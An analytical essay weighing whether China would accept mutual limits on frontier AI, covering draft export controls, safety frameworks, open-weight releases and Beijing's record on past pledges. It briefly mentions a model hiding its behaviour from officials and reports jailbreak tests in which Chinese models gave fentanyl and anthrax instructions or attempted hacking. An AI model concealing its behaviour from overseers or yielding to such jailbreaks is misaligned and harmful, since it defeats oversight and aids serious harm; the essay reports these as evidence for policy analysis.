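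Analysts disagree about how well China would handle a more serious AI incident. In interviews with *The Guardian*, summarised in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia argued that central control over infrastructure and business might let Beijing respond better than Washington. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thought neither government looked ready for a real loss-of-control incident. Both could be right, because the authority to disconnect a data centre is valuable only once officials learn that something has gone wrong, and a model that hides its behaviour could delay that.

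### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies involving models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It took comments until 15 November. Companies already have to register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad, or before a foreign owner takes control of them. This requirement lasts until a final list takes effect.

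荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, sets out the proposed thresholds. The core technology of a model would be restricted if any one of these conditions applied:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure that President Biden's 2023 executive order used to decide which American developers had to report to the government;
- it had at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model;
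- it ranked among the ten most capable models in the world.

The draft would also restrict agent systems that can choose reliably among at least 200 outside tools or coordinate at least 60 agents at once. It would ban the export of models trained on China's most sensitive class of data, and of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI.

None of this would stop a Chinese company from building a more powerful model. It could train one with ten times the threshold amount of computing, run it in China and sell access to foreigners. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms that the draft does not cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. In July, Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to go further and restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models.

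The rules restrain open models even less. They don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 points out that they would not apply to the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although both models have more than two trillion parameters, but would apply to Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that new open-source releases would get automatic licences, allowing export almost as soon as a company reports it. A firm would therefore face more paperwork to license a powerful model to one foreign customer than to release it openly, even though an open release would also make it available to the criminals that the ministry says it wants to keep such technology from.

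Much of this makes more sense as an attempt to keep ownership of valuable technology in China. 荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. Manus said in August that the deal was over.

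The ministry's spokesperson also gave safety reasons for the controls, saying they should help prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. A ban on exporting automated malware tools fits that aim. But the controls are at most a one-sided limit on the spread of certain abilities, because Beijing would decide who gets a licence and Chinese institutions could keep developing the same abilities.

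The draft shows that Chinese officials can define frontier models in numbers. A treaty that capped training would need similar thresholds. To enforce its list, the ministry will have to find out how much computing power companies used, but it will collect that information when technology leaves the country. A treaty inspector would need it before training began.

### Does censorship prove anything about restraint?

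These rules give coordination advocates a strong case that China has the capacity to restrain AI. Its regulators already know who runs the main public AI services, make developers test them, and can delay a launch until the results are acceptable. Baidu demonstrated Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after approval. Three years later, companies withdrew popular features to meet a deadline. Beijing also undid the sale of a company that had already left the country. Sheehan adds that China built this system without dramatically slowing innovation, so its leaders need not assume that every new duty would ruin the industry.

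The objection is that most of these rules exist to control speech, which the Party would do whether or not it would accept mutual limits. Controlling what a model says is also a different technical task from limiting what it can do. A company can pass the question-bank tests by filtering its training data and blocking certain words, without making the model less capable. Limiting capability means forgoing a training run, or stopping one that is going well, and giving up the profit and military advantage that might follow.

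Advocates can reply that institutions built for one purpose often end up serving another. Sheehan describes how regulators applied tools developed for information control to labelling, companion chatbots and, increasingly, agents. Wang similarly observes that over the past year Beijing has shifted its attention from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. The government can already use its filing system to demand 2,000 questions about politics, and it could use the same system to demand experiments on whether a model helps to make a virus. It would still need better tests and people qualified to run them, but it would not have to establish its authority over the companies from scratch.

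I find the reply convincing for public services and much less so for models inside a laboratory.

A public launch triggers the filing requirement, but a dangerous system might never be launched publicly. To catch such a system, officials would have to monitor training itself, through data centres, chips or electricity use, even when companies had strong reasons to mislead them.

Beijing's orders are not always enforced locally. *Local detours on a narrow path* uses cases from Chinese technology regulation, finance and energy policy to show how enforcement can fail. Bitcoin mining, like frontier AI training, depends on large, power-hungry computing sites. After Beijing cracked down on mining in 2021, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from 44 percent in May to zero in July. By September it was back above 20 percent, because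 many miners had carried on in secret. Frontier training would be harder to hide, since it needs thousands of advanced chips working closely together. But local governments are now offering AI companies money and cheaper rent, so some local officials would have a reason to overlook violations.

Greater control by Beijing over AI companies would also change how Washington should interpret a violation. If Beijing can make Alibaba remove a chatbot feature on schedule, it could not easily blame a disobedient company for a large secret training run. But the same control would help it hide a run it had approved.

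The evidence that Beijing wants to restrain capabilities is much weaker. Beijing has described the danger in some detail, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the government may regulate riskier open models more strictly. So far, however, its binding rules cover content, labelling and companionship, and it addresses loss of control mostly through guidance. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that AI safety has risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. The rules fit that account better than the hawks' view that Beijing's concern is pure pretence or MIRI's view that the government is eager to coordinate.

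Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts already consider their country's AI governance fairly comprehensive, and ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework. Some argue that if Washington is truly worried about frontier AI, it should regulate its own companies first.

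## What Chinese AI companies and state investment show

China's binding rules do not limit the size of the models developers can train. Companies' actions and state spending can be compared with official speeches. Beijing puts most of its effort into spreading the use of AI throughout the economy, which it could continue under some kinds of limits. But several Chinese companies are openly trying to build AI more capable than people, and some publish their strongest models for anyone to download.

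### Is China racing to build superintelligence?

American politicians and executives usually describe a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in a 2025 essay for The Wire China that China had not joined it. They wrote that most influential policy advisers in China doubted AGI was imminent, that the leadership had not made it a national target, and that China had no programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. In their view, the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

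China's main AI policy fits this account. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) published its plan for "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and foreign cooperation. The plan aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Much of it covers uses such as farm machinery, virtual teachers and health assistants. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the second target as integrating AI into 90 percent of the economy, but this overstates the target, since a new phone with AI features would presumably count.

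Gong Ke, a Chinese AI policy scholar, said in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* that the policy doesn't mention AGI or chips, because the government cares more about adoption. He is wrong about chips, since the State Council calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and in "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology". Companies need such clusters to train frontier models, but they also need a lot of computing power to run agents for a billion people, so the request doesn't show what Beijing wants the clusters for.

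The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, is also mixed. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Yet Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) points out that no consequential national policy document had mentioned AGI before. According to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), the draft proposed to "explore development paths" towards it. That wording is tentative compared with the core technologies chapter of the *15th Five-Year Plan*, which promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and other fields. The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but under brain science, next to research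 on cognition.

Frontier ambition is easier to find in the companies. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, writes that Chinese developers talk about AGI less than American ones do and compete more on other things. He names two exceptions, both of them large: DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. Wu told a conference in September 2025 that AGI would be only the beginning and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, with the internet company Tencent among the backers. Osawa, in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, reports that three big names from other parts of the technology industry have also begun building language models from scratch.

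ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. It concludes, as quoted in *Comprehensive up to date resources on the Chinese Communist*, that DeepSeek's success brought more high-level meetings and investment but no "whole nation" effort to pool resources, and that the question treats China as a single actor when it is a patchwork of actors. The piece predates the five-year plan's mention of AGI, but its conclusion still seems about right. Some Chinese companies are racing, and the state supports them but has not visibly organised a race of its own.

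Applying AI and pushing the frontier are also less separate than they appear in the debate. An agent that can do a day's office work unaided comes out of frontier training, so a government that wants agents in wide use has a reason to want stronger models. Sheehan accordingly describes both countries as in an accelerating race to build the most powerful systems.

How much China would give up by accepting mutual limits depends largely on where they are set. If Beijing isn't trying to build superintelligence, it would give up little by agreeing to a ban on it, and its agreement would reveal about as little as its promise on nuclear launch decisions did. A cap low enough to stop the next generation of agents would interfere with AI Plus, so accepting it would be a real sacrifice.

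### Money, computing power and the gap

China is spending far less on AI than the United States. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Chan. In February 2025, Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and later said it would spend more. The state's third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Those three multi-year commitments add up to about a sixth of what the four American companies planned to spend in a single year. That total excludes other Chinese companies and local governments, some of which invest directly. The city of Liuzhou, for example, put 200 million yuan into the robot maker UBTECH to get its robots into local car factories, according to Harvard's D3 Institute.

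The gap in computing power appears similarly wide. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in the AI supercomputers Epoch tracked, and China about 15 percent. This five-to-one ratio is rough because the group tracked only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, and both countries have built a great deal since.

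The models are much closer than the budgets. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of many models on many tasks, then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about twelve, so GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten on a task where DeepSeek V4 has an even chance. DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

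Other estimates make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) show Chinese models 6 percent behind in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at 3 percent. But percentages on familiar tests can mislead because the best models answer nearly every question correctly. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by only 96 to 90 percent on a public set of science questions, but by 78 to 44 percent on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. DeepSeek appeared to be about two months behind on the tests it chose for its own report.

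China's standing also changed during the year. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) of a gap of up to nine months. He blamed export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on a better model's answers. All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. American companies have restricted access to some of their strongest systems, so Beijing, like outside observers, probably doesn't know exactly how far behind it is.

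### Safety promises and safety practice

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with close ties to CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They promised to create safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier risks.

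Leading American companies had signed a more demanding text at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. The Chinese commitments contained no comparable promise to halt development or deployment.

The closest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. For each danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable risk. Developers can release a model normally while it stays below the yellow line. Once it crosses that line, they should strengthen safeguards and control who uses it. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or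 both.

Assessors classify a model by what it can do, who or what might cause harm with it, and where it will run. A model that is good at finding software flaws might therefore be acceptable in a sealed laboratory but not as an agent with internet access. In 2025 the laboratory assessed leading models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that models had also crossed the yellow line for help with biological and chemical weapons.

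A company that followed the framework would be accepting a limit on development, though it would judge its own compliance. But the framework does not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek, and neither has published its own. A comparison table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists a dated safety framework for each of five American developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The three Chinese companies still had not published one by the following summer.

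The Future of Life Institute also grades companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, judged nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for three of the six categories.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
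|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D− | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | Not graded | F | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies finished well behind the three American leaders, and all three failed on risk assessment, which covers the tests a company actually runs. But being based in China explains at most some of the difference. Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of Elon Musk's xAI and did better than Meta on harms that models are already causing, and a French company came last.

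The reviewers relied mainly on public documents and a survey, so a company that tests carefully but does not disclose it gets a poor grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Z.ai answered the survey but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, and one indicator is whether a company's leaders endorsed the institute's statement on the subject.

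Direct tests avoid some of these problems. In a 2025 test by CAISI using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected China's regulations, and they criticised the companies for deferring to government guidance, which one comment calls "complete passivity". Waiting for guidance is a poor safety strategy for a company, but it is less discouraging for mutual limits, because a company that waits for instructions will probably follow them. The companies may lack frameworks only because Beijing has not asked for any.

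The index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold, with some citing what competitors might do. American companies are therefore a shifting standard for judging Chinese companies, which had made few such promises.

### Releasing models that nobody can recall

Chinese companies dominate the supply of open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to a report by the platform Hugging Face described in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). Open-weight models cannot be recalled, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that they can be stripped of their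 safeguards and run where no one can monitor them.

Kimi K3 is an example of this. American and British government testers tried it on hacking tasks in the summer of 2026. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. It was still well short of the frontier. On 41 tasks built around flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never took control, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. Moonshot then released the weights under a custom licence, which will restrain only users who comply with it.

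This is some of the strongest evidence against Chinese restraint. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals would at least delay such releases until someone had tested the models, as the scientists in London proposed, and Beijing has the authority to do it.

The companies have commercial reasons to keep releasing open models. DW traces the strategy to American chip curbs, which pushed Chinese firms towards open models built on "good enough" technology. A company that lacks the chips to serve customers worldwide can let them run the model on their own hardware. Alibaba says it wants to cut costs and remove barriers for developers, according to Zhang (2026), *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. An investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) expects open models to draw customers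 and future revenue away from closed American ones. The state also encourages openness, and the State Council's AI Plus plan asks universities to consider giving course credit for open-source contributions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think official support is unlikely to fade soon because of the goodwill and influence China gains abroad.

Supporters of open release can point out that open models have trailed the best closed ones. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can fix weaknesses before everyone has the same abilities. The faster China catches up, the less time defenders have.

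Open release also counts against the idea that Beijing is secretly racing for a decisive advantage, since a state with that aim would be unlikely to let its companies give their best work to American rivals. The practice is therefore evidence against both the view that China is racing and the view that it is ready for restraint.

The officials' July discussions about foreign access and the draft export controls hinted at a change in 2026, but the companies have so far moved the other way. Alibaba had kept earlier models in its top "Max" line closed, but in August it decided to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. As Chong (2026) observed in *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate*, Chinese firms were pressing ahead with open-source tools and large-scale deployment in September, while American executives were calling for a slowdown. In late November, six weeks after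 the commerce ministry published its draft, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) celebrated Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world. *People's Daily* is the Party's own newspaper, so its praise suggested that a clampdown was not imminent.

### Does being behind make a freeze attractive?

China is behind the United States in frontier AI, which supports two opposite predictions. China might gain the most from a freeze because it would stop the United States from pulling further ahead, or the least because it would lock China into second place.

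An invented example shows what decides between them. Suppose that overtaking the United States is worth 10 to Beijing, losing the race is worth −10, and staying frozen in second place is worth −2. If *q* is the chance that China overtakes, racing is worth

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10.

This equals −2 when *q* is 0.4, so Beijing should want a freeze if it thinks its chance of overtaking is below 40 percent, and should race if it thinks the chance is higher.

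Fear of catastrophe makes a freeze more attractive. If racing also carries a 15 percent risk of a disaster worth −20, the value of racing becomes 0.85(20*q* − 10) − 3. The break-even chance of winning rises to about 56 percent, so China would prefer to stop even if it had a 50 percent chance of winning.

But suppose there is no risk of disaster, and losing is worth −1 instead of −10 because the loser can copy the winner's technology a few years later. Racing is then worth 11*q* − 1, which is at least −1. That is better than the −2 from a freeze, even if China has no chance of overtaking.

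So the first prediction holds if the race has a decisive winner and China expects to lose. Recursive self-improvement could produce such a race. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the view, common in San Francisco and Washington, that whoever first automates AI research wins, and adds that China is not close to doing so by current assessments. A Chinese official who believed this should badly want a freeze. He might also consider acting against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips, and that would be worse than racing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that Beijing might do this if it thought American companies were nearing AGI.

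The second prediction holds if leads don't last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals will copy whatever the leader builds, as the Soviet Union did when it ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. It estimates that the gap between the two countries' models has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two or three, even as chip controls tightened. An official who accepted those figures would see a freeze as an offer to stop just as China was catching up.

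Beijing's conduct fits the second view better. Its advisers doubted in 2025 that AGI was near, its industrial policy is a plan for decades of steady growth, and its newspapers publicize a shrinking gap with the United States. Beijing's conduct could change quickly if American systems began to improve themselves in ways Chinese companies could not match.

Beijing's answer may also depend on how a freeze is designed. If the two governments capped the size of training runs at the level of the best American models, China could keep training larger models until it reached the cap, and keep spreading AI through its economy in the meantime. If they froze the number of AI chips each country owns, the American advantage in computing power would become permanent. A ban on releasing the weights of frontier models would fall mostly on Chinese companies, since the leading American ones already keep their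 best models closed. Beijing could reasonably accept the cap on training and refuse the other two.

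## Past Chinese pledges and the charge of strategic signalling

Chinese leaders warn about losing control of AI while Chinese companies publish their strongest models for anyone to download. Hawks explain this contrast by charging that Beijing talks about safety to slow American companies, win over developing countries, loosen chip controls and learn what American laboratories know, while building as fast as it can. Beijing's intentions are hard to observe, but outsiders know roughly what it did after making other promises about technology and weapons.

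### The case against Beijing

Chris McGuire led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council after working on arms control with Russia at the State Department. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing's AI priorities come from fear of falling further behind the United States rather than fear of what terrorists might do with a dangerous model. He says China thinks it can close the gap, so it treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it lacks. He cites the only official AI dialogue of the Biden years, where by his account American experts described shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls.

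McGuire also writes that leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow reached their first two nuclear agreements within nine months. He concludes that China is extremely unlikely to accept limits that stop it from catching up, would probably break them if it did, and could not be caught cheating.

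Senior officials make a cruder version of the charge. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026 that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Within days of Amodei's call for a slowdown that month, Trump called the push a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

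McGuire's version is harder to dismiss because he says what would change Beijing's behaviour. He thinks that if tighter export controls stretched the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, China would want a deal to limit American AI and would fear reprisal if it cheated.

### Four motives, four predictions

Hawks usually present the four motives together, but each predicts different behaviour.

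A government that talked about safety mainly to slow American companies should welcome an American proposal to slow down. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, China's commerce ministry attacked the proposal. He had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, which gave Beijing a separate reason to object. But if Beijing had mainly wanted the slowdown, it could have praised that half of the proposal and ignored the rest. State media instead made the hawks' charge against the American side, and Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who saw a plan to contain China.

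If Beijing mainly wants to win over developing countries, it would likely make generous offers to governments without frontier laboratories and keep its safety language too vague to require concessions from anyone. WAICO, the AI organisation that Xi launched in July 2026, fits this pattern well. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts 29 founding members, all from the Global South (Russia is on the list), and reports a Chinese official's private remark that Beijing wants to add many more. Alex Colville of the China Media Project found an unusually frank statement of the commercial purpose in an expert commentary published with China's 2025 safety framework. The commentary said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

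Wanting foreign customers could still lead to real safety work, since those customers may want proof that models are safe. Colville's own tests suggest it hadn't yet. With a trick that OpenAI had long since blocked, he got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for producing fentanyl and anthrax.

If China joins AI safety talks to get chips, its officials should raise export controls whenever AI is on the agenda and lose interest in talks that leave those controls out. They do raise them often. But Xi asked President Obama to ease controls on civilian high technology in September 2015, according to the White House transcript *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), years before Washington restricted AI chips or Beijing warned about loss of control. Beijing makes this demand in so many settings that hearing it at a safety meeting is weak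 evidence of why the Chinese delegation came.

McGuire's terms would make a fair test of China's motives. He wants any dialogue to cover only safety, with no negotiation over chips, so China should withdraw if it was taking part only to get chips. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would instead consider loosening the chip export controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. China would sign such a pact even if it wanted only the chips, so Washington would have to release them in stages as China complied.

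A government seeking information would probably press for technical talks and send engineers with many questions. McGuire's account of diplomats complaining about export controls does not fit that pattern well. He also writes that China has long sought an AI safety dialogue, but another former Biden official told ChinaTalk that Beijing's first response was "essentially a cold shoulder". The official said Beijing changed its approach after realising that the world was looking to the two powers, which suggests concern for its reputation more than espionage. Americans also have a motive to gather information through talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports an argument by Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, that talks help Washington understand China's weaknesses and how to exploit them.

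Beijing's conduct is therefore fairly consistent with wanting chips and international standing, but it does not fit well with a plan to slow American companies or question their experts.

### The 2015 promise on hacking

Xi's promise about trade secrets is probably the closest precedent for a promise about AI, because it concerned secret work on computers that either government could deny. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced one large campaign to a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and in May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five of the unit's officers. By the summer of 2015, Obama had authorised sanctions against hackers and those who profit from hacking. SecurityWeek mentions reports that his government was preparing to use these sanctions against China.

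During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, China and the United States each promised not to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property by hacking, or knowingly help others do so, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015).

The last clause did not restrict ordinary espionage. A Chinese agency could steal the plans of an American fighter jet for China's air force, but not to help a Chinese manufacturer sell aircraft. In China the same state-owned group may build both military and commercial aircraft, and an investigator who finds the break-in can rarely tell how the thief meant to use the files. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* because neither government trusts the other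 to judge intent.

The two sides also set up a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue and a hotline. They did not agree to any inspections or penalties, but Obama threatened at the press conference to use sanctions if necessary and asked, "are words followed by actions?"

The best-known count of what happened next is *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, which had bought Mandiant. It identified 262 break-ins over roughly three years by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China. Of these, 182 hit American networks and 80 hit targets in 25 other countries, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016). Break-ins fell by 90 percent in two years. They were down to about ten a month after the agreement and kept falling, according to Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low*. But 13 groups were still breaking into corporate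 networks between September 2015 and June 2016.

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that Beijing appeared to be keeping its word. The Diplomat wrote, from the same figures, that the agreement had had only a small impact. The timing supports The Diplomat, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and was steepest in the summer before Xi's visit. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, attributed the decline partly to the indictments and the embarrassment of exposure. FireEye also pointed to Xi's military reforms, which brought scattered hacking units under central control. The promise seems mostly to have confirmed a change that Beijing was already making, under threat of sanctions and partly for its own reasons.

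Even the decline is uncertain, because FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so hackers who had learned to hide would look as if they had stopped. Laura Galante, FireEye's head of threat intelligence, said in Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was hard to know whether the remaining intruders worked for the state or had economic motives.

Then the theft apparently resumed. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative (USTR) concluded that China "continues its policy and practice, spanning more than a decade," of breaking into American firms' networks for commercial information, in a report quoted by Asia Times. In November USTR said the theft had since grown "in frequency and sophistication", according to FreightWaves. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials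 said Beijing had broken its promise, which China denied.

USTR was building a case for tariffs, so it had a reason to judge China harshly. But the tariffs came after its March report, so they cannot have caused the theft described there. USTR also counted at least eight occasions since 2010 when Beijing had promised to drop parts of its system for extracting foreign technology, according to a summary by the USC US-China Institute. The fairest reading is that Beijing partly kept its hacking promise for a year or two, while it expected punishment for breaking it.

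### Xi's words about the Spratly Islands

At the same press conference, Xi said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Nansha (Spratly) Islands, which several countries claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, the remark surprised many American officials, who immediately tried to build on it although its meaning was unclear. The White House's list of agreements from the visit doesn't mention the South China Sea.

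China had almost finished a three-kilometre runway on one reef when Xi spoke. By the end of 2016, researchers in Washington had published satellite pictures of anti-aircraft guns on the artificial islands. In 2018 American officials reported that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them, and in 2022 the American commander in the region said that at least three were fully militarised. Beijing has said that it is entitled to defend its territory and has blamed American naval patrols for militarising the sea.

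Hawks cite this as a clear broken promise, and on any ordinary meaning of "militarization" China did what Xi said it didn't intend to do. But the case is weaker evidence about treaties, because Xi stated an intention orally without defining the word, and the United States gave nothing in return. It is a good guide to how far a foreign government should rely on a Chinese leader's spoken assurances, including the speeches about keeping AI under human control.

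Outsiders could also detect the guns and missiles easily, because anyone could buy satellite pictures. But no one had agreed on what would happen if China armed the islands, so little happened when it did.

### Nuclear tests, the ozone layer and edited embryos

China has kept some promises for decades, including its moratorium on nuclear testing. It carried out its 45th test on 29 July 1996, announced a moratorium to start the next day, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests, so China accepted a freeze while it had far less experience. That counts against the idea that Beijing never agrees to stop when it is behind. But China had kept testing for nearly four years after the last American test, and stopped only when it had finished the series it wanted.

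The treaty has never come into force because China, the United States and several other countries have not ratified it, so nobody can demand an inspection. But its monitoring network works, and can detect an explosion equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT almost anywhere. No outsider has shown that China has carried out a test of that size since 1996.

The dispute is about smaller explosions. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting secret tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of muffling them so that seismic stations would miss them. Beijing denied it. Robert Floyd, who heads the monitoring organisation, said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. The stations had recorded two tremors on 22 June 2020, but they were too weak for anyone to determine their cause. A few months before the accusation, Trump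 had ordered American testing to resume, so his administration had a reason to make it whether or not it was true.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China joined in 1991, after the members had set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs and given them ten extra years to comply. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. China ended nearly all production of the main group, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in 2007, more than two years early.

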